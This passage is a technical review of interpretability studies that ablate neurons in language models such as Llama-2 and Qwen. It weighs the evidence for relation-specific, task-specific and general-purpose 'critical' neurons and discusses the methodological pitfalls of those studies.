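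For each relation, the researchers set aside 50 facts for testing. They turned the rest into prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:" and kept those the model answered correctly. An answer counted as correct if its first two tokens matched the object. For comparison, they drew four times as many prompts from the other relations.

They then averaged each neuron's output over all tokens of a prompt and measured how well this average separated the relation's prompts from the others. The measure is average precision. If all prompts are sorted by the neuron's output, highest first, and $r_k$ is the position of the $k$-th of the relation's $P$ prompts, it is roughly

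$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

If two of ten prompts are about chief executives, a neuron that ranks those two first and second scores 1, and one that ranks them first and fourth scores $(1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75$. In a large set where one prompt in five belongs to the relation, a neuron unrelated to the relation scores about 0.2. Liu and colleagues called the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons the relation's neurons.

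Average precision depends only on the order of the outputs. Suppose a neuron's output is always about 5.1 on prompts about chief executives and 5.0 on everything else. The neuron would score 1, and the method would select it as specific to the relation. Zeroing it would then remove an output of about 5 from every text the model processes, not just the difference of 0.1. If the neuron is active in every language, it has a high activation entropy, so the method of *Language-Specific Neurons* would reject it.

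The neuron count also needs converting, because Liu and colleagues counted the outputs of all three matrices in each MLP block as neurons. This gives 835,584 neurons in Llama-2-7B and 1,310,720 in the 13B model. Each of the 7B model's 32 layers has 11,008 outputs of $W_{gate}$, 11,008 of $W_{up}$ and 4,096 of $W_{down}$. Zeroing an output of $W_{gate}$ or $W_{up}$ switches off one MLP neuron. An output of $W_{down}$ is one entry of the vector that the block adds to the residual stream, so zeroing it stops every MLP neuron in the layer from writing to that entry.

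The 3,000 selected units are 0.36% of all units on this count, and zeroing them switches off at most 0.85% of the 352,256 MLP neurons. The $W_{down}$ outputs probably contributed little to the effect, because zeroing 3,000 units chosen from that matrix alone did not consistently harm performance on the target relation. Selecting only from $W_{gate}$ worked nearly as well as selecting from all three matrices.

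### Losses on the same relation

Zeroing a relation's 3,000 neurons lowered accuracy on the 50 held-out facts for most relations, in both the 7B and 13B models. The drop was moderate for some relations, such as the company that makes a product, and accuracy fell to zero only for the countries of landmarks in the 13B model. Zeroing 3,000 random neurons, averaged over ten draws, made little difference.

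The held-out facts had different subjects from the facts used for selection, so the neurons can't just be specific to particular people or companies. Liu and colleagues conclude that they are specific to the relation, which the two sets share. But the sets also share prompt templates, and they must share some answers when a relation has few possible ones, such as the seven continents. A neuron that responds to the word "CEO" or makes "Asia" more likely could therefore pass this test.

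The researchers translated the held-out prompts into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese and zeroed the neurons found with English prompts. In the 7B model, accuracy fell in nearly all the languages, so the neurons respond to more than English wording. Liu and colleagues connect this with evidence that models convert other languages into a mostly English representation in their middle layers, where most of the relation neurons were. The language-specific neurons in the earlier study were mainly in the first and last layers.

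In the 13B model, however, zeroing the neurons for the relation between landmarks and their countries removed every correct answer in English but not in German. The model could therefore still connect landmarks with countries, and its general text generation still worked, at least in German. It had lost something it needed only for the English prompts.

### Losses and gains on other relations

Many relations shared neurons. In the 7B model, the sets for people's mothers and fathers shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and those for occupation and position in a sport shared 297. Two random sets of this size would share about 11. The parent relations also had many subjects in common, which may explain part of their overlap, but the other relations shared almost no subjects.

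Liu and colleagues compared the neurons for relations with those for the concepts that relations connect. They selected 3,000 neurons for each of 11 kinds of subject, such as companies or landmarks, using prompts with unrelated relations. In the 13B model, the neurons for the chief executive relation overlapped with those for companies, and the neurons for the headquarters relation overlapped with those for cities. But most neurons were in either a relation's set or a concept's, not both.

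The ablations also showed sharing between relations, which Liu and colleagues call neuron versatility. In both models, zeroing the neurons for a person's sport lowered accuracy on positions in a sport, but not the reverse. Zeroing the neurons for fathers harmed answers about mothers, and zeroing those for constellations harmed answers about the continents of landmarks, which Liu and colleagues explain by a common notion of location. In the 13B model, removing other relations' neurons harmed most relations less than in the 7B model, although removing the neurons for the countries of landmarks harmed several relations about places.

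In other cases, removing one relation's neurons improved answers about another, an effect Liu and colleagues call neuron interference. The 7B model's answers about mothers improved when they removed the neurons for any of five other relations, most of which have no obvious connection to mothers. Removing the neurons for chief executives slightly improved answers about headquarters in both models. Removing those for countries improved answers about continents in the 7B model but harmed them in the 13B model. The researchers believe some neurons interfere with the model's processing of other relations, and that a smaller model is less able to separate relations.

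Small gains are weak evidence for this. With 50 test facts, each one is worth two percentage points. If an ablation corrected some answers and spoiled none, it would have to correct at least six, a gain of 12 points, to reach the 5% level in a two-sided sign test. A gain could also come from the scoring, because a model that begins its answer with "Her mother was" gets no credit even if it then gives the right name. An ablation that only made the model answer more directly would therefore appear to improve recall.

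### Removing more neurons

The number 3,000 was a choice, so Liu and colleagues repeated the ablation with nine set sizes: 10, 50, 200, 500, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000. For each size, they measured accuracy on the target relation and the average accuracy on the other 11. In the 7B model, the damage developed roughly as follows:

| Neurons set to zero | Share of all units counted | Target relation | Other relations, on average |
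|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.006% | Constellations fall from 80% to 50%, with a similar fall for instruments; several others change less | Stable |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | 0.36% to 1.2% | Most relations have fallen substantially | Begin to fall |
| 50,000 | 6.0% | Occupation still at about 20%; most others at or near zero | Reduced but seldom near zero, except after removal of the headquarters neurons |

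The 13B model followed the same general pattern, but occupations and the makers of products levelled off as the sets grew.

The difference between constellations and occupations may depend on the number of possible answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that a relation with fewer distinct objects may have fewer critical neurons. This is consistent with some of the selected neurons promoting particular answers. If a few constellations account for most of the test facts, removing a few neurons that promote those names would lower accuracy by many points.

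In a further test on the 7B model, Liu and colleagues took the held-out prompts that the model answered correctly with 1,000 neurons off but not with 3,000 off. There were 103 across the 12 relations. When they zeroed only the additional 2,000 neurons, the model failed on 25 of these. It answered the other 78 correctly with either group off, but not with both off. The researchers call this neuron cumulativity. The abstract of the published version describes it as several neurons contributing jointly, with no single neuron fully encoding a fact.

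Neurons that aren't specialised could also produce this pattern. Suppose the right answer scores 3 units higher than its nearest rival, and each group of neurons contributes 2 units to that lead. Removing either group leaves a lead of 1, and removing both leaves the right answer 1 unit behind. The same would happen if the two groups supported any correct answer, or the question format.

Liu and colleagues counted how many documents in Dolma, an open collection of training text, mention both the subject and the object of each fact. In most relations, facts that the model still got right without the 3,000 neurons appeared in more documents than facts it lost. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in the 13B model (p = 0.03) but not in the 7B model (p = 0.11). If the model prefers the correct answer by a wider margin for common facts, those facts would survive any kind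 of damage better.

*Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, questions the use of one cut-off for every relation. It reports that the choice of internal signal affects which neurons the method finds, and that the number of relevant neurons varies by relation. A set of 3,000 may therefore be too small for one relation and larger than necessary for another. The paper attributes the weak result for the makers of products to the category, which mixes different kinds of product. Ablating neurons for car makers alone had a much stronger effect.

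### How Liu and colleagues explain the wider damage

Liu and colleagues attribute the losses on other relations to versatility, because larger sets include more neurons shared by several relations. They note that the effect is clearer between closely linked relations, such as a person's sport and position. Performance on other relations seldom approaches zero, even with 50,000 neurons switched off, which they take as a sign of high specificity. They do not attribute the general decline to damage to text generation.

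The researchers mention text generation for one case only. When they switched off the 50,000 neurons for the headquarters relation, accuracy on every relation approached zero, "possibly because some of these neurons underlie more general generation capabilities of the model". They cite *Massive activations in large language models* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) and *The super weight in large language models* (Yu and colleagues, 2024) for this suggestion. The paper's February 2025 version, which contains this passage, does not test it.

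The number of neurons alone probably didn't cause the collapse. Those 50,000 neurons make up at most 14% of the model's MLP neurons. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, zeroing a random 15% in the chat version of the same model lowered its English XNLI score by 6.4 points. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the random control in Liu and colleagues' study used only 3,000 neurons, but it suggests that the headquarters set contained some unusually important neurons.

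These neurons may have nothing to do with headquarters. Qin and colleagues found that silencing three neurons could wreck a model's output on all text. Suppose Llama-2-7B had one neuron that was similarly indispensable, and that it was no more likely than any other to rank high for a relation. Each list of 50,000 would then have a 6% chance of including it, and on average 0.7 of the 12 lists would contain it, which is close to the one collapse observed among 12 relations. If so, larger sets would include general-purpose neurons simply because they are larger.

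Researchers looking for the neurons responsible for the collapse could start with those found only in the headquarters set, since switching off the other 11 sets of 50,000 did not cause one. They could switch these neurons back on in groups to see whether a few are enough to restore the answers. If not, the collapse may come from a combination of neurons, some of which other relations also use.

### What a test on ordinary text would add

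Hirlimann and colleagues report that the overlap between relations is structural and not a by-product of shared subjects. This supports the view that relations share neurons, but it does not show what those neurons do. They might represent something that several relations need, such as location. They might also help the model answer any prompt that ends in "Answer:", or support all text. In each case, switching them off would lower accuracy on several relations.

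Two-token answers can't distinguish these possibilities, because a wrong city and a stray comma both score zero. Accuracy also doesn't reflect damage that leaves the answer unchanged. If removing 3,000 neurons cut the right answer's lead on other relations from 3 units to 0.5, accuracy would stay the same, and the neurons would look specific to the target relation.

Measuring perplexity on ordinary text at every set size would reveal general damage even where accuracy has not yet changed. The text should be unrelated to the target relation, and random sets of the same size should be switched off for comparison. If perplexity stayed flat while accuracy on other relations fell, the switched-off neurons would probably be shared among factual questions. General damage would better explain at least part of the loss if perplexity rose as accuracy fell. Perplexity might also rise at 1,000 neurons,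 before accuracy on other relations changed, which would mean that the apparently specific sets already include neurons the model uses for other text.

The French experiment in *Language-Specific Neurons* comes close to this design. The researchers raised the share of neurons they counted as language-specific from 0 to 10% in steps. At each step, they zeroed the French ones and measured perplexity in every language. French text became much harder for the model to predict, and Spanish was the only other language with a large rise in perplexity.

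For relations, the test would also need mean ablation, which would replace a neuron's output with its average on ordinary text, because average precision can select a neuron whose output is high on all text and only slightly higher on the target relation. If perplexity returned to normal under mean ablation but the target relation stayed impaired, the neuron's added contribution to recall would be specialised, although the model would still need the neuron's usual output.

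## Testing one task's neurons on other tasks

Liu and colleagues tested all their relations with short factual prompts of the same form. Other studies compare tasks that have less in common, such as translation, arithmetic and legal questions. The researchers select neurons for each task, switch off the neurons for one task at a time, and measure how well the model does on every task.

### Double dissociation

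Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right on two tasks, naming capitals and adding numbers. A researcher selects neurons for each task and zeroes one set at a time, with these invented results:

| Neurons set to zero | Capitals | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Those selected for capitals | 45% | 78% |
| Those selected for addition | 77% | 40% |

The result for the capital neurons would be weak evidence on its own, because recalling capitals might be the more fragile task and the first affected by any damage to the network. Switching off the addition neurons rules this out, because the model then loses addition but can still recall capitals. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and look for it in patients with different brain injuries, such as one who has lost language but can still reason and another with the opposite problem.

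Either set could still contain general-purpose neurons. If each ablation left its own task at 20% and the other at 55%, the dissociation would remain, but ablating each set would also lower accuracy on the other task by 25 points. Ablating random neurons as a control would show whether that loss is unusual. The dissociation also doesn't show what the neurons do. The answers are names in one task and digits in the other, so ablating neurons that merely promote names or digits could produce the same results, even if those neurons stored no facts and did no addition.

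Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, ran this test on two groups of six tasks. The classification tasks included judging the sentiment of a review and deciding whether two sentences mean the same. The generation tasks included writing summaries and questions. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a mixture of tasks, then scored neurons by the absolute value of activation times gradient, counting each column of both MLP matrices as a neuron. They switched off the top 10% for one task and tested all six tasks in its group. Averaging their results gives these losses:

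| Task group and measure | Task's own neurons off | Another task's neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, points of accuracy | 11.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Generation, points of Rouge-L (similarity to a reference text) | 13.6 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

Switching off another task's neurons did about as much harm as switching off random ones, so the lists seem to have contained few neurons that all the tasks needed, beyond those in any random tenth of the network. But the model had been trained on tasks like these, which may have made its neurons more specialised than usual. None of the 12 tasks tested factual recall.

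### Overlap by chance

Many researchers also compare the lists of selected neurons directly, which takes less computation than ablation. Any two long lists share some neurons by chance. If two independent lists contain fractions $p$ and $q$ of a model's $N$ neurons, they share $pqN$ on average. Overlap often means intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both lists by the number in at least one. Its expected value is roughly

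$$J = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

For lists of equal size, this simplifies to $p/(2-p)$. Two random selections of 0.1% overlap by 0.05%, two of 10% by 5.3%, and two of 40% by 25%. If overlap instead means the share of one list that also appears in the other, the chance value for two 40% selections is 40%.

In Leng and Xiong's data, the overlap between tasks depends heavily on how many neurons are selected for each task. They combined the neurons selected for three of six classification tasks, did the same for the other three, and measured the intersection over union of the two sets. It rose from 20.8% to 53.9% and then 84.5% as they raised the share of neurons selected per task from 10% to 30% and then 50%. Selecting neurons at random for each task would have given 15.7%, 48.9% and 77.8%, so chance alone could account for most of the rise.

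The formula can also underestimate chance overlap, because it gives every neuron in the network the same probability of being listed. If the neurons listed for two tasks all come from the same half of the layers, the expected number of shared neurons doubles, even if the lists have nothing else in common.

In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) used the overlap between the neurons used in different tasks to argue that models have both general-purpose and task-specific neurons. Their system runs language models on small devices by loading only some of the MLP neurons. They ran Llama-3.2-3B on 100 prompts from each of three tasks: questions about everyday physical problems, summarisation, and translation from German. They then selected the 40% of neurons in every layer with the highest absolute activations.

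They report that these selections overlapped by 68% to 72% between pairs of tasks, and by about 60% across all three. They then report an overlap of only 24% to 26% between tasks, also for the top 40%, and present it as proof that each task activates its own neurons. If they measured intersection over union, two random selections would overlap by about 25%, so a neuron's high activity in translation would not help predict its activity in summarisation. If each task did activate its own neurons, the overlap would be below 25%.

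It is unclear whether chance explains the low figure, however, because Kabakibo and colleagues don't give their formula. If they measured the share of one list found in the other, 24% to 26% would be below the 40% expected by chance and would suggest real separation. But neither this definition nor intersection over union makes the figure consistent with the earlier result. Even if the earlier 68% to 72% is a share of one list, it corresponds to an intersection over union of 52% to 56%, still about twice the later figure. The two selections must have differed in some way the paper doesn't describe.

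Kabakibo and colleagues also split each task's prompts into ten groups of ten and found that the groups' neurons overlapped by 58.6% for the physical questions and up to 69.5% for summarisation. In the earlier measurement, the neurons for two different tasks overlapped about as much as those for two groups of prompts from the same task. The smaller samples were noisier, which would lower the overlap within tasks, but these figures provide no evidence of task-specific neurons.

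The higher overlap between tasks is far above chance on either definition, so many neurons are probably highly active on all three tasks, but this doesn't show that the tasks need them. In the accuracy tests, the researchers loaded a mixture of neurons ranked highly for one task and neurons ranked highly across tasks, so the results don't separate the effects of the two groups.

### Removing the neurons that seven tasks share

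In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much the neurons for different tasks overlap and also tested the effect of switching them off. They used seven models and seven tasks. Five tasks were multiple-choice, covering Chinese law (LexEval), US law (LexGLUE), Swiss law (LEXam), medicine (MedQA) and everyday physical problems (PIQA). The other two were school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and translation (WMT19). For each task, they scored each neuron by its activation times its gradient, averaged over training examples. They then set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero on separate test examples.

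The neurons tested include outputs of attention matrices as well as MLP outputs. For most models, the list sizes match the total number of outputs from $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$, plus the queries, keys and values in attention, so an MLP neuron can appear twice, once for each matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, the highest-scoring neurons were concentrated in the queries and keys, so the results for these models are partly about attention.

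Onami and colleagues called a neuron shared if it was in all seven lists:

| Model | Neurons per list | Shared by all seven lists | Other tasks when one task's list is zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | Mostly unaffected |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 (5.6%) | Nearly all fall close to zero |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 (5.7%) | Nearly all fall close to zero |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 (7.3%) | Mostly unaffected |
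| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 (14.0%) | Mostly unaffected |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 (19.6%) | Nearly all fall close to zero, except with the GSM8K and LexGLUE lists |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 (36.9%) | Nearly all fall close to zero, except with the GSM8K list |

If the lists were independent, the probability of a given neuron being in all seven would be about $8 \times 10^{-17}$, so we would expect no shared neurons in any of these models. But six of them have hundreds or thousands. GPT-OSS-20B may be an exception only because of how the researchers counted its neurons. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and uses a few of them for each token. Its list size implies a total of about 261,000 neurons, which is too few to include those of every expert. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B has 1.1 million.

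The researchers then removed the shared neurons from each list and zeroed only the rest. In the four models where accuracy on other tasks had collapsed, it now fell only on the task used for selection. They conclude that some models have general-purpose neurons, and that excluding these reveals task-specific neurons in every model.

Qwen3-8B provides the best evidence for this conclusion. Its 316 shared neurons make up less than 6% of each list and about 0.03% of all the neurons counted, yet leaving them switched on was enough to preserve performance on the other tasks. The shorter list is unlikely to explain so large a difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the subtraction removed more than a third of each list, so some of the improvement could come from switching off fewer influential neurons. A fair comparison would instead remove from each list 2,055 neurons with equally high scores that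 were not in all seven lists.

The share of shared neurons doesn't predict which models collapse. Both Qwen models collapsed with less than 6%, while Gemma-3-12B did not with 14%. Every list for Gemma-3-12B contains the same 1,310 shared neurons, so each ablation switched all of them off, yet the model could still do the other tasks. These neurons scored highly for seven tasks but were mostly not needed for them, so they are not general-purpose even though they are shared. Zeroing only the shared neurons in each model would directly test whether losing them is enough to cause a collapse.

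The neurons left after subtraction are not necessarily specialised, either. A neuron in six of the seven lists stays in all six, and testing an eighth task could only shorten the shared list. The procedure also misses neurons that are needed for all text if they score just below the top 0.5% on one task.

The results also depend on the size of the lists. Onami and colleagues tried the top 1%, 0.5% and 0.3% of neurons, and chose 0.5% because task-specific neurons were clearest there. Zeroing the top 1% reduced scores on nearly all tasks to almost zero, probably because the longer lists included more general-purpose neurons. With the top 0.3%, they found task-specific effects only for certain tasks in five of the models, such as translation in Gemma-4-E4B. Choosing the cut-off with the clearest separation probably makes the neurons look more specialised than they would on new tasks.

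### Scores below guessing

PIQA has two options per question, so a model that had lost only the relevant knowledge would guess and score about 50%. When Onami and colleagues zeroed the neurons selected for PIQA, accuracy fell to between 0% and 2.3% in six of the seven models. The models probably stopped giving answers that the scoring program could recognise, which is also the likely reason for the 3% that Wang and colleagues measured on XNLI.

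This makes it unclear what the task-specific neurons do. They can't just support multiple-choice answers in general, since Gemma-3-12B mostly kept its performance on the other multiple-choice tasks. But they might be needed to respond to PIQA's particular prompts rather than for knowledge of the physical world. Reading the models' answers would help distinguish these possibilities, as would a score based on the relative probability of the two answer options.

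Some of the models scored very low on some tasks before any ablation. Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.8% on PIQA and 2.4% on LexEval. Such scores can hardly fall, so they can't show whether another task's neurons matter. GPT-OSS-20B scored 5.0% on MedQA and 11.2% on PIQA, and zeroing its PIQA neurons raised the PIQA score to 23.1%.

Switching off random neurons, as a control, also changed the scores considerably. In 19 of the 49 combinations of model and task, the model scored higher than with all neurons on, and in 13 the gain was more than 10 points. GPT-OSS-20B rose from 20.0% to 46.6% on US law. Switching off random neurons can't add legal knowledge, so it probably made the model's answers easier to score. In other cases, scores fell sharply, as when Gemma-3-12B dropped from 39.8% to 7.4% on Swiss law. Onami and colleagues nevertheless describe performance under random suppression as almost identical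 to the baseline.

Two of the three models that seemed to have task-specific neurons without any subtraction are therefore hard to interpret. Gemma-3-12B is the best evidence, because most of its baselines are well above guessing. Qwen3-14B had high baselines on most tasks, and its random controls were close to them, but its performance on nearly every task collapsed until the researchers subtracted the shared neurons.

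### Comparing prompts that differ in one detail

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* avoids the problem of unrecognisable answers by comparing the probabilities of two given continuations. Its 46 tasks cover language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Each item is a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in one detail that changes the right answer. For example, the right continuation is "are" for "The keys on the table" and "is" for "The key on the table".

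The researchers scored every MLP neuron by

$$\left(h_i^{\mathrm{orig}} - h_i^{\mathrm{alt}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}$$

Here $h_i^{\mathrm{orig}}$ and $h_i^{\mathrm{alt}}$ are the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and $L$ is the lead of the correct continuation over the other. They measured the activations at the last token of the prompt and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters.

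The lists of two tasks had an average overlap (intersection over union) of 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. Chance would give about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share many more neurons than independent lists would. In a model of two million neurons, with 2,000 per list, an overlap of 3.0% is about 117 shared neurons, compared with two expected by chance. The difference was smaller for longer lists. With the top 5% of neurons, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them.

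The main ablation was counterfactual, meaning that the selected neurons' values were replaced with those from the other prompt of the pair. Neurons were always tested on a different task from the one used to select them. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when both tasks were in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they were not. Neurons selected for language tasks lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks but by less than 0.5 points in the other domains. Neurons selected for the other domains lowered language accuracy by 0.4 points. This is a double dissociation between language and the three kinds of reasoning. The difference between effects within and outside the domain was smallest for social reasoning (7.9 points versus 2.0), where it was not statistically significant.

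However, the method can miss general-purpose neurons. If a neuron supports all English text and has an activation of 5 on both prompts about keys, the difference is zero, so its score is zero. The counterfactual ablation can't reveal its role either, because it would replace 5 with 5. As in Arora and colleagues' method, a neuron that raises "is" and "are" equally also scores zero.

The language neurons in this study are therefore only those that help the model choose between forms such as "is" and "are", not all the neurons it needs to produce language. General-purpose neurons tend to be left off every list, so the small overlap between language and reasoning neurons doesn't show that a model has few that are general-purpose.

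To test whether the choice of ablation mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with averages and with zeros. The table gives the loss of accuracy in points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains:

| Neurons selected for | Values from the other prompt | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
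| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

If the selected neurons also had an important general function, setting their activations to zero should have sharply reduced accuracy in other domains. Accuracy there fell by less than one point, which is good evidence that these neurons are not needed for reasoning in general. But the test covers only neurons that were already on the lists. The neuron with an activation of 5 on both prompts is not on them, so it stays switched on throughout.

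Losses within each domain were much smaller when the neurons were set to zero or to their average values than when they were given values from the other prompt. For formal reasoning, the loss fell from 32.9 points to 6.2 with zeros. Much of the original effect therefore came from giving the model information pointing to the wrong answer. With the neurons off, the model could still solve most of the problems.

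Comparing two continuations also misses some kinds of damage. If an ablation makes "is" and "are" both a hundred times less likely, the right word is still the more likely of the two, so accuracy doesn't change. The researchers examined free text in one example, where they asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band changes after days in a hot car. They zeroed the top 5% of neurons for one domain at a time. Without the language neurons, the model's physical reasoning stayed correct but its answer contained grammatical errors. Without the physical-reasoning neurons, the answer was grammatical but wrong. These results are only an illustration because there was one answer per condition. Measuring perplexity on a large body of text would be a stronger test.

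The researchers also considered whether tasks in a domain share neurons only because their prompts use similar words. The same analysis of GPT-2, which fails at most of the reasoning tasks, separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. In the larger models, sharing a domain still predicted overlap after the researchers controlled for prompt similarity. The control that captured sentence meaning reduced this effect most, so similar wording probably explains part of the overlap.

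Factual recall is not among the 46 tasks. The closest is a language task in which the model completes a phrase such as "sapphires, and other" with a category such as "gems". Some physical tasks also depend on general knowledge, such as whether charcoal absorbs light. No task requires the model to complete a fact about a particular person or place, so the results don't show whether neurons for such facts are separate from those for grammar.

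### Circuits for grammar and for knowledge

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) divide domains differently, distinguishing formal linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to achieve something). Grammar and word forms count as formal, while reasoning and world knowledge, including facts, count as functional. The distinction comes from neuroscientists who argue that the human brain has a language network separate from the regions used for reasoning.

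They compared five formal and five functional tasks in five models, studying the connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks rather than neurons. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough for the model to do the task when all other connections take their values from a corrupted prompt. For "The keys on the cabinet", the corrupted prompt might be "The key on the cabinet".

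Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with one another. The researchers therefore found no single set of connections that served all the formal tasks. This seems to conflict with the 46-task study, where language tasks shared neurons and depended on one another's. The results may differ because one study examined connections and the other examined neurons. The choice of tasks may also explain the difference, since three of the eight language tasks in the 46-task study tested the same kind of agreement, between words such as "this" or "these" and the noun that follows.

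Hanna and colleagues also tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task, which they call cross-task faithfulness. This test did separate the two groups, with formal and functional circuits performing other tasks of their own type better than tasks of the other type. Two circuits that overlap very little can still perform each other's tasks, for example if they share a few essential connections or reach the same result by different routes. Low overlap between two lists of neurons is therefore also weak evidence that they have separate functions.

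This test checks what is sufficient for a task, whereas ablating the task's neurons checks what is necessary. But it too can miss general-purpose parts, because the corrupted prompt is also an English sentence and supplies whatever it has in common with the original prompt.

### Recall against reasoning

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, tested factual recall directly. They used 30 recall questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and 30 reasoning questions. The reasoning material included linguistic puzzles, in which the model must work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from translated sentences. They identified parts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that behaved differently on the two kinds of question, then disabled them:

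| Parts disabled | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with recall | −15% | −2% |
| Associated with reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random control | −2% | −2% |

This is a double dissociation with a random control, but the test is small, with only 30 questions per task. A loss of 15 percentage points is four or five questions, fewer than the six that a sign test needs for significance at the 5% level. The abstract reports a consistent pattern across the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, but the experimental set-up names only the one Qwen model, and the conclusion lists Llama and Mistral as future work.

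The intervention also combined layers, attention heads and MLP neurons, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from neurons. Fartale and colleagues classed 15 of the model's 28 layers as specialised for recall. Disabling all 15 would almost certainly have destroyed the model's output on every task, so they must have disabled a smaller part, but the paper doesn't specify which.

The two kinds of question also differ in ways other than recall and reasoning. A question about the capital of France is short and familiar, while a puzzle can contain several sentences in a language such as Chickasaw. Roughly a third of the MLP neurons differed significantly in activity between the two sets, and some of them may respond to unfamiliar words or long prompts. A closer comparison would use only pairs built from the same facts. In one such pair described by Fartale and colleagues, the reasoning question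 states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. Even in this pair, the model must recall "Paris" to answer the recall question, while the reasoning question already contains its answer, "Europe".

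## Neurons whose removal damages all text

The studies so far started from a fact, a relation or a task, and found general-purpose neurons by accident. Qin and colleagues started from ordinary text instead and looked for neurons that a model can't work without, which they call critical neurons. They searched 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

### Searching for critical neurons

The search has two stages. The first ranks all neurons by how strongly they react to noise. The researchers feed the model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, add random noise to the vectors that represent its tokens, and record how much each neuron's activation changes. If $A_s(x)$ is the activation of neuron $s$ on the passage and $\epsilon_k$ is the $k$-th sample of noise, the neuron's score is

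$$\mathrm{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|A_s(x) - A_s(x + \alpha\,\epsilon_k)\right|$$

with $K = 100$ samples and a noise scale $\alpha$ of 5. The second stage sets the neurons to zero in order of rank, adding one at a time, and stops when perplexity on the passage has risen tenfold.

Three neurons were enough in six of the models. The median was five and the maximum was 45. The table shows six of the 21 models, with perplexity on a larger collection of Wikipedia text:

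| Model | Critical neurons | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.86 | 22,100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4 | 13.36 | 379,000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The collapse is not equally sharp in every model. When Qin and colleagues raised the threshold from a tenfold to a hundredfold increase in perplexity, their search found no set of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B whose removal reached it, even with 1,000 neurons switched off.

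The choice of passage made little difference once the passage had about ten tokens. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, 16 passages in five languages all led to the same three neurons. The neurons also stayed the same across related models. Removing the seven neurons found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from an earlier model, Llama-3-70B, raised that model's perplexity from 4.35 to 33 million.

The researchers then tested three of the largest models on seven benchmarks, including factual questions, mathematics and code. Every score fell to zero because the models printed strings of backslashes or jumbled symbols, which the scoring programs counted as failures.

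### How three neurons removed "Paris"

In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is asked "What is the capital of France?" with up to three critical neurons switched off. With the first off, "Paris" has a probability of 0.738. With the first two off, the probability falls to 0.457, but "Paris" is still the most likely token. With all three off, the probability falls to 0.000005, and "Paris" ranks 30,698th.

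Without the three neurons, the model also answers with backslashes when asked who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* or what 2 + 2 is, and the search that found them used no question about France. Testing only the question about France could therefore wrongly suggest that these neurons held the fact. The weights that connect France with Paris may be intact, but the model can't use them to produce an answer.

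Switching off the second neuron lowered the probability of "Paris" by 38%, more than the average fall of 29% when Dai and colleagues zeroed a fact's knowledge neurons in BERT. The models are too different for a direct comparison, but the example shows that switching off neurons with no special connection to a fact can lower the correct answer's probability by that much while it remains the model's top prediction.

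Qin and colleagues also switched off every combination of the four critical neurons in two small Llama models. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity was 17.9 with all neurons on, at most 24.9 with any three of the four off, and 1.59 million with all four off. The 3B model behaved similarly, so any one of the four is enough to keep these models working.

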